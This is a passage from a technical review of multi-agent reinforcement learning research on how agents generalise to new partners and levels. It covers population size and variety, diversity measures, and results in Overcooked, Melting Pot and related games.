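| HarvestPatch | 6 | Partly in conflict | 1 for each apple picked |
| Traffic Navigation | 8 | Separate goals on shared roads | 1 for reaching a goal, −1 for a collision |
| Overcooked | 2 | Shared | 20 to both players for each soup, 1 for putting a tomato in a pot |
| Capture the Flag | 4, in two teams | Shared within a team, opposed between teams | Quake's points for captures, tags and so on |

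HarvestPatch is a social dilemma, in which each player gains by doing something that harms the group. Apples grow in patches. If at least three apples are left in a patch, each missing one has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at every step. The chance is 0.5 per cent with two apples left, 0.1 per cent with one, and zero once the patch is empty. Whoever picks the last apple gets a point, and everyone loses the apples that the patch would have produced.

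For each episode, the system drew the players at random from the population and could draw the same agent more than once. A population of one is therefore ordinary self-play. Each agent trained for the same number of steps whatever the population size, so training eight agents took eight times as much computing as training one. The researchers did not use population-based training, so no agent copied a better one.

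### More levels

A level is one randomly generated map. In the first experiment, agents trained by self-play on 1 to 10,000 levels, then played on 100 new ones. The table gives their average rewards.

| Game | Trained on 1 level: familiar level | Trained on 1 level: new levels | Trained on 10,000 levels: familiar levels | Trained on 10,000 levels: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | 152.4 | 96.9 | 114.6 | 112.5 |
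| Traffic Navigation | 65.5 | 6.3 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| Overcooked | 359.7 | 0.4 | 284.4 | 274.0 |
| Capture the Flag | 213.6 | 3.0 | 161.7 | 150.5 |

Agents trained in only one kitchen served almost no soup in any other. When agents trained on more levels, the gap in reward between familiar and new levels nearly closed in all four games, although rewards on familiar levels fell. Part of that fall may be due to chance, because each agent in the first column trained on a single level of its own, and some levels have far more apples than others.

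The researchers therefore also compared agents on one level that all of them had trained on. In Traffic Navigation, the number of other levels made no difference. Overcooked pairs did best if they had trained on 100 or 1,000 levels. In Capture the Flag, agents trained on this level alone had an Elo rating of 604. The rating peaked at 1245 with 100 levels and fell to 1124 with 10,000. So some variety helped even on a familiar map, perhaps because it is hard to learn to navigate from a single large map with few rewards.

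### Measuring variety in behaviour

A larger population is not necessarily more varied, since agents that learn together may all end up playing alike. To check for this, McKee and colleagues introduced expected action variation, which is roughly the chance that two agents drawn from the population act differently in the same state.

To compute it, they collect a pool of states from simulated games, put every agent in each state, and sample its actions repeatedly to estimate how likely it is to take each one. If two agents take action a with probabilities p(a) and q(a), they differ in that state by

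½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

where the sum runs over all actions. The researchers average this difference over the states and over all pairs of agents. A result of 0 means that all the agents have the same habits, and 1 means that no two agents ever choose the same action.

Suppose a population consists of three walkers from the corridor game, and the pool contains two states:

| Chance of stepping right | Walker 1 | Walker 2 | Walker 3 |
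|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is approaching | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The corridor is empty | 50% | 50% | 80% |

With only two actions, the formula gives the difference between two walkers' chances of stepping right. Walkers 1 and 2 don't differ in either state. Walker 3 differs from each of them by 1 in the first state and by 0.3 in the second, or 0.65 on average. The expected action variation is therefore (0 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 3, or about 0.43.

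Walkers 1 and 2 both toss a coin in the empty corridor, so they will step to different sides half the time, but the measure treats them as identical because they have the same odds of choosing each side. The measure equals the chance that two agents act differently only if each agent always does the same thing in a given situation. It also counts walker 3's preference in the empty corridor, where the choice of side has no consequences. McKee and colleagues acknowledge this second limitation, noting that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome.

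### More partners

In the second experiment, populations of up to eight agents, or 16 in Capture the Flag, each trained on a single level. Behaviour became more varied in every game as the population grew:

| Agents in the population | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
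| 16 | – | – | – | 0.48 |

The measure averages over pairs of agents, so adding more agents of the same kind would not raise it. The members of larger populations must therefore have been less alike, as Kim also found with drawings.

The researchers then mixed agents from different populations on the level they had all trained on. They put one agent with five from another population in HarvestPatch, with seven in Traffic Navigation and with one in Overcooked. In Capture the Flag, two agents from one population played two from another, so only the opponents were new. The table gives average rewards for the first three games and Elo ratings for the last.

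| Agents in the population | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191.6 | 56.8 | 199.5 | 751 |
| 2 | 190.5 | 55.7 | 263.6 | 936 |
| 4 | 186.7 | 57.5 | 281.1 | 1042 |
| 8 | 184.2 | 58.8 | 302.9 | 1123 |
| 16 | – | – | – | 1145 |

Population size made no significant difference in HarvestPatch or Traffic Navigation. In Overcooked, rewards were about 50 per cent higher with eight agents than with one, and well over half of that gain came from adding the second agent. The gains in Capture the Flag also shrank as the population grew. By the Elo formula, a population of two would beat a single agent 74 per cent of the time, while a population of 16 would beat a population of eight only 53 per cent of the time.

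This is better evidence for the value of varied partners than the ablation of the original Capture the Flag agents, where the population also benefited from population-based training. Here the only changes were the number of agents and the computing they needed. The researchers also picked the agents for each match at random, so a large population got no advantage from having one agent that happened to be strong.

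However, all these agents trained and played on a single level, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger population helps on new levels, or whether varying both levels and partners helps more than varying either alone.

The Capture the Flag ratings also can't be used to compare the two kinds of variety. All ratings started at 1000, and the winner of each match gained the points that the loser lost, so the average in each tournament stayed at 1000 however good the players were. The population of 16 reached 1145, and self-play agents trained on 1,000 levels reached 1142 on the shared level, but they played in different tournaments. Self-play agents trained on one level played in both and got 751 in one and 604 in the other.

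### Why two games showed no gain

McKee and colleagues give no specific reason for the two null results. Their closest comment is a warning that different actions can have the same outcome. The explanations below are inferences from their data and from related work.

One possible explanation is that the experiment was too small to detect a modest gain. The researchers trained 20 populations of each size for Overcooked but only five for HarvestPatch and Traffic Navigation. The spread between runs suggests that a gain of up to about a fifth could have gone unnoticed in either of these two games. A gain of one half, as in Overcooked, would probably have been detected there. But the Overcooked gain would probably not have been statistically significant with only five runs, because scores in that game varied more.

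Some agents may also have had little to learn from more partners because they already coped with strangers. In Overcooked, self-play agents earned about 360 points with copies of themselves in a familiar kitchen but only about 200 in the mixed pairs. In Traffic Navigation the corresponding figures were 66 and 57, and in HarvestPatch agents did no worse with strangers. These figures come from different sets of runs, so only the large loss in Overcooked is clear.

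Playing with strangers caused surprisingly little difficulty in the traffic game. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, used an earlier version of the game with ten players. Different training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents from incompatible runs earned less together. The walls scattered around McKee's levels may have left agents less choice of route, which would fit the low variation in their behaviour. If conventions did form, a larger population would not have helped much, because agents that learn together tend to settle on the same side. Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that even training against a mixture of partners doesn't solve the problem of incompatible conventions. They instead gave each agent a few examples of how the group it would join behaves.

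HarvestPatch needs a different explanation, because behaviour there was almost as varied as in Overcooked. A selfish agent gains in the short term from taking the last apple, whatever its neighbours are like. If the neighbours differ mainly in the routes they take between patches, meeting more of them gives the agent no reason to change its policy. In Overcooked, by contrast, a cook earns nothing by waiting for a tomato that its partner never brings, and in Capture the Flag an opponent can exploit a predictable habit.

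Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this view in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*. They measured how strongly agents influence each other in a given scenario, and found that this measure predicts how much the benefit of varied partners differs between scenarios.

### Partners with different motives

A population can also vary in what its members want. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, trained populations of 30 agents, five of which played at a time. Each agent had a target angle θ* and received

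r − w × |θ* − arctan(r̄ / r)|

where r is its own reward from the game, r̄ is the average reward of the other players, and w sets the strength of the motive. An agent with a target of 0° wants all the reward for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants the others to have everything.

In HarvestPatch, groups from populations with mixed targets averaging 45° earned 764 points in total, compared with 666 when every agent had a target of 45°. The difference is small relative to the spread between runs. The average target mattered much more: mixed populations earned 553 points at an average of 15° and 1,168 at 75°. Populations made up entirely of 90° agents did best, with 1,553.

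The result was different in Cleanup, where apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river. Mixed populations averaging 75° earned 1,939 points, compared with 564 for uniform 90° populations. This suggests that variety helped, though the lower average may account for some of the difference, since the researchers trained no uniform population at 75°. These scores also measure how well a population does among its own members, which may not predict how well it does with strangers.

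### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of tests for how well agents generalise to new partners. Researchers may train their agents in a game for as long as they like. The agents then play the same game with a background population, a set of held-out partners that the test designers trained to behave in particular ways. In some tests, a few of the agents join a larger group of background partners and have to adapt to its conventions. In others, the agents are the majority and have to cope with a few background partners. A third kind of test fills every place with copies of one agent, to find out what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

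The first version had more than 80 tests in 21 games. For each game, the researchers trained a group with one agent per player, up to 16 agents. Some of these groups scored well in training but poorly with strangers. In the Stag Hunt, agents rewarded for the group's total score learned only to cooperate, so strangers who defected could exploit them. Agents rewarded for their own score did better in most games, but in Clean Up, another version of the river game, only agents with shared rewards did much better than chance. In one game about chemical reactions, a group did well until copies of one member had to fill every role. Its members had divided up the work in training and relied on each other.

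These results show that learning in a group doesn't by itself prepare agents for strangers. The researchers did not vary the groups, so we can't tell whether a larger or more varied group would help. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained four agents with different target angles (five for Externality Mushrooms), froze them, and then trained a selfish agent with them as partners. They trained a second selfish agent with the same number of partners, all selfish. The table gives average scores over the tests in each game, scaled so that the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst scores 0.

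| Game | Partners with varied motives | Selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Varied motives helped slightly in the Stag Hunt, where the agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent always defected. Madhushani and colleagues explain that each training partner either always cooperated or always defected, and defection is the best response to both. Some test partners, however, played tit-for-tat, which means copying the other player's last move. In this game, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim nothing. Over ten rounds with tit-for-tat, constant defection earns 14 points and constant cooperation earns 30. No training partner had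 ever rewarded cooperation in this way, so the variety lacked the one feature that mattered. (This may depend on the pool, since *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) reports that agents trained with a mixture of fixed and learning opponents did come to cooperate.)

Training with partners of varied skill helped more than training with partners of varied motives in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the player who eats them and others reward the rest of the group. Adding earlier, weaker versions of the partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, raised the score from 0.619 to 0.764 when the partners had varied motives and from 0.612 to 0.846 when they were selfish. Weaker partners had brought a similar benefit in Overcooked.

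### High scores without cooperation

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) expanded the suite and supplied the baselines for a public contest in 2023. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 23 teams reached the final, which used 51 held-out tests in four games. Eight teams beat the best baseline. The winner used hand-written rules for each game instead of learning agents, and these rules included a way to tell the team's own agents from strangers.

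The contest scored teams only on their own agents' points, and many high-ranking teams left the strangers with low scores. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided its territory. Teams could also practise on 22 public tests, and Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the final tests resembled these too closely.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the results to estimate each entry's social abilities. The top entries were more likely to score well in tests that required no cooperation, while some lower-ranked entries seemed better at cooperating. An agent may therefore score well with strangers in a mixed-motive game only because it is good at taking advantage of them. Trivedi and colleagues recommend also measuring how the strangers fare. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive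 Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the contest's successor, which tests whether agents built on language models can keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners.

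## Cooperative cooking: which differences between partners matter

The HarvestPatch results show that a population can become more varied without its members doing better with strangers. Two 2026 studies examined this more closely in Overcooked, with results that seem to conflict. In one, the agent with the most varied training partners did worst with strangers. In the other, more varied training partners raised the agent's score with whichever stranger suited it least.

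### The most varied population did worst

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) published the first study, *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*. They built their population by quality diversity optimisation, which searches for good solutions of many different kinds. They described each team of two cooks by three counts: onion pick-ups, dish pick-ups and ingredients put in the pot. They divided each count into ten ranges, giving 1,000 combinations, and kept the best-scoring team found for each. They tried 25,000 teams, all made by changing the last layer of the network of an agent that could already cook.

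The researchers compared this population with four others, produced by Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), MEP, TrajeDi and HSP. TrajeDi rewards agents for following different sequences of actions, and HSP gives them random preferences for tasks such as picking up onions. The researchers trained an agent with each population and tested each agent in six kitchens with held-out partners from ZSC-Eval.

They measured two kinds of variety. The spread in skill is the variance of the teams' average scores. For the spread in tasks, they treated each team as a point whose coordinates are its task counts, and estimated how much space the points fill:

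V = Σ log(λ_i + 0.000001)

where λ_1 to λ_5 are the variances in the five directions in which the counts vary most.

| Training population | Spread in skill | Spread in tasks | Points lost when the partner changes | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| HSP | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
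| Quality diversity | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The new population had the widest spread in tasks and the lowest score with strangers. The rank correlation between these two measures was −0.4 across all five populations, but +0.2 without the new one.

The fourth column comes from a test of whether the agent adapts to its partner. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced the partner with another from the training population. An agent that has learned how its first partner behaves should lose points after the switch. The HSP agent lost 33, while the quality diversity agent gained about 9, which suggests that the quality diversity agent played the same way with everyone. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, although ranking five populations at random would give a correlation at least that high about one time in nine. Hedayatian and colleagues still recommend,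 based on this result, training agents to model their partners.

### More kinds of partner, better worst case

In *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model describes in words many ways a cook might behave, such as an "onion-to-pot master", and selects the most realistic, relevant and specific descriptions. It then turns each one into a short program that plays the game. Another model checks from the program's play whether it behaves as described, and an adviser model suggests corrections.

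To measure variety, the researchers convert each description into a vector e of length 1 that represents its meaning, and average the distance

√(2(1 − e_k · e_l))

over all pairs of descriptions k and l. The distance is 0 if two vectors are identical.

In the main experiment on variety, every agent trained with eight partners. Depending on the condition, one, two, three, four, six or eight of these were distinct and the rest were copies. The researchers repeated each condition five times with new partners. For the test partners, they scripted four cooks with different habits in advance, without using a language model.

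Diversity rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then levelled off. The average score followed a similar pattern, rising 34 per cent with the fourth partner and little after that. The worst-case score changed more. With only one or two distinct partners, every agent scored about zero with at least one test cook. With three or more, the average score with the least suitable cook rose to as much as 39 points, or about two soups.

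In a separate comparison of methods, PopGen agents averaged 31 points with their least suitable cook, compared with 11 for CoMeDi agents, 2 for MEP agents, and 0 for self-play and FCP agents. However, the PopGen scores had a standard deviation of 45 across five runs, so in some runs the agent must have served almost nothing with that cook. PopGen's lead over CoMeDi in average score was also within the error bars.

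The way the agents divided the work helps explain these scores. The self-play and FCP populations consisted mostly of cooks that fetched onions, so agents trained with them seldom had to fetch any. These agents put no onions in the pot when paired with the test cooks. The PopGen agent split its work almost evenly among loading onions, starting the pot, scooping soup and serving it.

### Different behaviour, same best response

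An agent learns a new skill from a new partner only if that partner requires a different response. For example, thirty partners that fetch onions by different routes and at different speeds may all just need the agent to serve the soup.

Suppose an agent may meet three cooks. Two only fetch onions, but the second takes twice as many as the pot needs and leaves the rest on a counter, so its task counts look quite different. The third only serves. These are the (invented) scores:

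| Agent's policy | Tidy fetcher | Wasteful fetcher | Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve soup | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Fetch onions | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Some of both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Serving is the best response to both fetchers, and fetching is the best response to the server, so two responses cover all three partners. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, by Rahman, Cui and Stone, defines a coverage set as any set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. A coverage set is minimum if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. "Some of both" is not in the minimum set because it isn't the best response to any partner.

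An agent that can recognise its partner and knows both responses scores 10, 9 and 10. If it can't tell the cooks apart and meets each equally often, it does best to serve all the time, which averages 6.7 but earns only 1 with the server. Without the wasteful fetcher, serving would average 5.5 and doing some of both would average 6, so the agent would learn the compromise and never score below 6. The redundant partner therefore lowers the agent's worst score from 6 to 1. (In practice, a second fetcher might also help a neural network learn to recognise fetchers in general.)

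It is usually impossible to list every partner and work out the minimum set. Rahman and colleagues' method, L-BRDiv, instead trains a fixed number of partners p_i together with a response r_i to each. It maximises the total of S(r_i, p_i), the expected return of each pair, on condition that for every other pair j

S(r_i, p_i) ≥ S(r_j, p_i) + τ and S(r_i, p_i) ≥ S(r_i, p_j) + τ

where τ is a small margin. Each response only has to be slightly better than the others with its own partner. LIPO, by contrast, pushes the scores of mismatched pairs as low as possible, which is why it left out two corners in the earlier example.

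L-BRDiv produced clearly better agents than LIPO and a similar method in three of four small games. In one of those three, players could collect objects in six different orders, and L-BRDiv found responses for four or five of them. It had no advantage in the fourth game, where every mismatch scored zero and all the methods found the full set of responses.

Wang and colleagues turned the same idea into a measure, best-response diversity. They train a best response to each candidate partner, record its task counts, and compute the determinant of the table of similarities between responses. For two lists of counts scaled to length 1, with dot product c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 0 if both partners need the same response, however differently they behave. When they instead selected partners by how differently the partners behaved, the best responses were less varied.

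### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Neither 2026 study measured best-response diversity. Hedayatian and colleagues searched for teams with different task counts and then measured the spread of task counts, so they were almost certain to find a large spread. That spread doesn't measure how many different responses those teams called for.

PopGen's measure has a different weakness: it compares what partners are supposed to do. On average, the programs matched their descriptions in only about two thirds of the games checked. Teiletche and colleagues also had the language model turn the same descriptions into reward functions, and trained a partner on each. These partners matched their descriptions only 43 per cent of the time, and agents trained with them did worse than agents trained with the programs in all four games tested. The descriptions were equally diverse in both cases, so their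 diversity can't explain the worse results.

Skill also varied about a third as much in the quality diversity population as in the others, which included partly trained agents. Such agents had mattered a great deal in FCP, and some of ZSC-Eval's test partners are only half as good as the rest. The lack of weak partners could therefore explain much of the poor result.

A third possibility is that the population required many responses but the agent failed to learn them, as in the signalling game of Ni and colleagues. In Overcooked too, their specialists' advantage over a single agent grew with the size of the pool. Ni and colleagues group partners by how well two teams do after swapping members, compared with how well they do with their original members, so partners who differ only in harmless habits share a specialist.

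The swap test can't distinguish an agent that plays the same way with everyone from a perfectly adaptive agent whose partners all need the same response, because neither loses anything when its partner changes. Training a separate best response to each of a sample of partners, and comparing those responses, would help determine which explanation is right.

The PopGen experiment is better evidence about cause and effect, because it varied only the number of distinct partners, while the five populations in the other study differed in many ways. But the findings are compatible, because a few partners that specialise in different jobs can make an agent more robust, and a population with a wide spread in task counts may not contain such partners.

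### How test partners decide which method wins

In each study, the winning method trained its agent with partners much like the test partners. ZSC-Eval makes its test partners by rewarding agents for random combinations of tasks, and HSP makes its training partners in nearly the same way. PopGen trained its agents with programmed cooks that specialised in different tasks, and tested them with other programmed cooks of the same kind.

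Wang and colleagues showed how much this can matter by ranking five methods with four kinds of test partner. The COLE method keeps adding partners to its population during training. These are the ranks in Counter Circuit.

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
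| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three different methods came first, depending on the test partners. COLE came first with self-play agents but fourth with people. In the Coordination Ring, MEP came first in every test, and ZSC-Eval's ranking agreed with the human ranking no better than the human proxy's did. Five methods and two kitchens are too few to show that ZSC-Eval can replace tests with people.

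ZSC-Eval selects its test partners by best-response diversity and adds earlier, weaker versions of them. It also divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. An agent that earns 40 points therefore gets a normalised score of 0.4 if the best possible score with that partner is 100, and 1 if it is 40.

In this test, larger training populations clearly helped only in kitchens with several recipes, where cooks need more strategies. They also helped less with expert test partners than with weaker ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that even large populations contain too few experts who play in different ways.

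### Partners that sabotage strangers

Rewarding each new partner for being incompatible with the earlier ones is one way to find partners that need different responses, but it can produce the handshakes and sabotage that CoMeDi was designed to prevent. Increasing the reward for difference may not help either. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) reports that in the card game Hanabi, partners all acted alike without such a reward, but too large a reward made them play worse without adding further variety.

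Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that CoMeDi doesn't always succeed. In the Cramped Room, CoMeDi's agents scored 220 in self-play but only 2 when paired with each other, because they stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop their partner from finishing a dish.

To fix this, they require every partner to be rational, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one possible teammate. In the corridor, a walker that keeps left qualifies because keeping left is a best response to a teammate who also keeps left, but a walker that lies down and blocks the way doesn't, because it scores zero with every teammate.

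To enforce the rule, the researchers give each partner a helper agent, called a manipulator. The partner trains mainly to score well with its manipulator, with a small amount of practice with the other partners. The manipulator predicts how its behaviour will affect the partner's next learning step, and plays so that the partner learns habits that clash with those of the rest of the population. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

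Agents trained in this way scored 240 in the Cramped Room, both in self-play and with each other. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen contains very little genuine diversity. However, when they used a similar method to look for weaknesses in a self-play agent, they found a rational partner with which it scored 4.6 instead of 240. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling clockwise, but the partner went anticlockwise. An inflexible agent can therefore fail in this kitchen when its partner follows a different convention, though a more flexible agent can cope with both.

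The rule also has a loophole if taken literally. A cook that uses a handshake without losing any reward is still a best response to a copy of itself, because the sabotage never happens in their games. Practice with other partners may therefore help prevent sabotage, since it rewards each agent for cooperating with them.

Rahman and colleagues take the opposite view in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents*, arguing that methods should allow for saboteurs because real teammates might behave like that. But if training has to cover every possible handshake, each may need its own response, which would make the minimum coverage set enormous. In practice, the plausible partners have to be chosen somehow. PopGen uses a language model to choose them, while ZSC-Eval limits how many tasks a partner can have preferences about and still rewards it for serving soup.

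### Partners with human limits

Researchers can also decide which partners are plausible by starting with what people can physically do. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) tries this in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

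The researchers trained 45 partners with different reaction times and eyesight. A partner typically needs 140 to 190 milliseconds to see a change and act on it, and must then pause before its next action. It notices a change in speed only above a threshold, which varies between partners from 7 to 11 per cent, and a similar rule applies to tilt. All the partners pursue the same goal, so their differences come from these limits and from chance in training.

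In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone. On 15 of 22 measures, the limited partners behaved more like these people than unlimited agents did. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times per second, compared with 1.6 times for limited partners and 6.1 times for unlimited agents. The limited partners still differed from people much more than people differed from each other.

The researchers then trained agents to control the main engine alongside these partners or one of three other kinds, and tested the agents with held-out partners of all four kinds.

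| Training partners | Score with the same kind of partner | Score with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with human limits | 203 | 267 |
| Population-based training | 278 | 243 |
| FCP | 280 | 233 |
| One partner that learned alongside the agent | 243 | 223 |

Only the first agent did better with unfamiliar kinds of partner, but this was mainly because the limited partners were the hardest for every agent. With kinds of partner that neither agent in the comparison had trained with, it did as well as the agents from population-based training and FCP.

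With the limited partners themselves, it scored only 10 to 30 points more than the other agents. Most of the difficulty therefore seems to come from the partners' clumsiness, which no teammate can fully make up for, rather than from a need for the agent to respond very differently. Partners in a population can vary greatly in skill and still require much the same behaviour from the agent.

None of these agents had yet played with people, but Simmons and colleagues were planning a trial in which 100 participants would each play with all four types. The trial was also meant to show whether the agents rank in the same order with human partners as with artificial ones.

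## Cooperative cooking: varying the kitchen instead of the partner

The cooking methods described so far train an agent in one kitchen and vary its partners. Jha and colleagues instead always trained their agent with a copy of itself, but in a new kitchen every game. McKee and colleagues had already found that training on many levels prepares agents for new levels. Jha and colleagues tested whether it also prepares them for new partners, including people.

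Let S(a, p, m) be the expected score of agent a with partner p in kitchen m. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) keeps the kitchen fixed and maximises the average of this score over partners. Jha and colleagues' method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), pairs the agent with itself and maximises the average of S(a, a, m) over kitchens.

### A new kitchen for every game

The generator keeps the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removes everything else. It puts an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving counter in random places that a cook can reach, then adds more of each wherever there is room. If a wall divides the kitchen into two rooms, one cook starts in each. The generator also turns some kitchens by 90 degrees. It can produce up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens, too many for an agent to memorise a routine for each one during its 3 billion steps of training, or roughly ten million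 games.

Jha and colleagues kept the five original kitchens for testing. These were only partly new to the CEC agents, which had trained in kitchens with the same walls but with the objects in different places.

The researchers compared CEC with three methods that train in a single kitchen: ordinary self-play, FCP and E3T. In E3T, an agent practises with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and learns to predict what its partner will do. All the methods trained for the same number of steps, and the single-kitchen agents were tested in the kitchen they had trained in. CEC agents still scored highest in cross-play, averaging 131 points. Another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the original kitchens raised their score in that kitchen further. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the FCP and E3T agents scored zero. CEC agents without the extra training did best in these kitchens,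 while those with it averaged 42.

A high cross-play score can also mean every training run happened to settle on the same convention. The researchers therefore paired agents trained by different methods, and CEC agents did about as well in these mixed pairs as agents trained with a population.

Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in the Coordination Ring. CEC agents scored significantly higher with people than FCP agents did, but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in those kitchens. People nevertheless rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and they collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent loses points when it steps aside for a person or goes along with a person's poor plan.

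### Memorised routes

In a fixed kitchen, an agent can learn a sequence of movements, such as walking to the third square from the left and picking up whatever is there. Jha and colleagues argue that such a sequence fails when every kitchen is new, so the agent has to learn what onions, pots and plates are for. That knowledge remains useful when a partner does something unexpected. They also think the agent develops habits such as keeping out of its partner's way because these habits help in almost any kitchen.

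The agents' movements in Counter Circuit fit this explanation. One self-play agent had learned to circle clockwise and another anticlockwise, and they did badly together. Each kept to a narrow route and seemed to use at most one pot. A CEC agent moved around the kitchen more evenly, spent most of its time near the objects needed for cooking, and could work with either self-play agent.

CEC agents also needed a memory, but there is only weak evidence that they use it to adapt to their partner during a game. In the small grid game with two green squares, agents without memory never earned a positive reward in training, even with copies of themselves, so their problem was more basic than coping with unfamiliar partners.

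### Unfamiliar states

An unfamiliar partner may follow a different convention, and it also leads the game into states the agent has never seen. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) argues that these states cause most of the failures in the standard kitchens.

They illustrate the difference with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights up a numbered bulb. The number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, whichever button she presses. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He needs no agreement with Alice to do this, but if he trains by self-play, he sees only the bulbs that his own Alice uses, and he fails when another Alice presses a different button. A Bob who trains with an Alice that presses buttons at random guesses correctly every time with every Alice.

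To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by self-play. At intervals they paired the agents with each other, without training them, and saved every tenth state from these games. The agents then went back to self-play, but began each game from one of the saved states.

| Kitchen | Usual start: with a copy | Usual start: with strangers | Varied starts: with a copy | Varied starts: with strangers |
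|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starts more than doubled the score with strangers in the Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, and almost eliminated the loss in Forced Coordination. Unfamiliar states were therefore a large part of the problem. But in the Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to agree on a direction, agents still scored 71 points less with strangers than with copies, down from 118.

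The test was also easier than it looks, because the unfamiliar test partners were the same agents whose games had supplied the starting states. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its test partners tend to create, and a new group of partners might create different ones.

### Choosing which kitchens to practise in

Many generated kitchens are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much, so curriculum methods choose kitchens based on the agent's performance. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for these methods that pairs agents with new partners in new kitchens. According to Jha and colleagues, the benchmark's generator can produce kitchens where making soup is impossible, and agents trained on it did poorly with new partners.

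*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) used 6,000 generated kitchens, checked to make sure the cooks could reach everything they needed. The agent's partners were saved earlier versions of itself. For each partner, the system kept a list of the kitchens where the agent had scored lowest with that partner. It chose the partner whose list contained the lowest score, then usually picked a difficult kitchen from that list.

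When paired with a human proxy, the resulting agent did better than three alternatives in all five test kitchens. One alternative was ordinary domain randomisation, which picks kitchens at random. In tests with 20 people, the new agent did best in every kitchen except the hardest.

The other two alternatives chose kitchens by regret, meaning here how far a score falls below the best possible score. In cross-play they did worse than choosing kitchens at random, although choosing partners by regret had worked well in GOAT. GOAT measured regret in actual games, whereas these two curriculum methods estimated it from errors in the agent's predictions of its score. Those errors may be a poor guide to what a better team could achieve.

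As in MEP, choosing combinations by low score can waste practice on ones that are too hard to learn from. You et al. acknowledge this, and also that an agent's own past versions offer few distinct strategies.

### New partners in new kitchens

Jha and colleagues also tried varying the partner, by combining CEC with E3T so that half of the partner's actions were random. The average score in the original kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They think that random actions and changing kitchens together made learning too noisy, and that a larger network or longer training might help. We can conclude little from this about combining varied kitchens with a real population of partners, since random actions don't amount to a different way of cooking.

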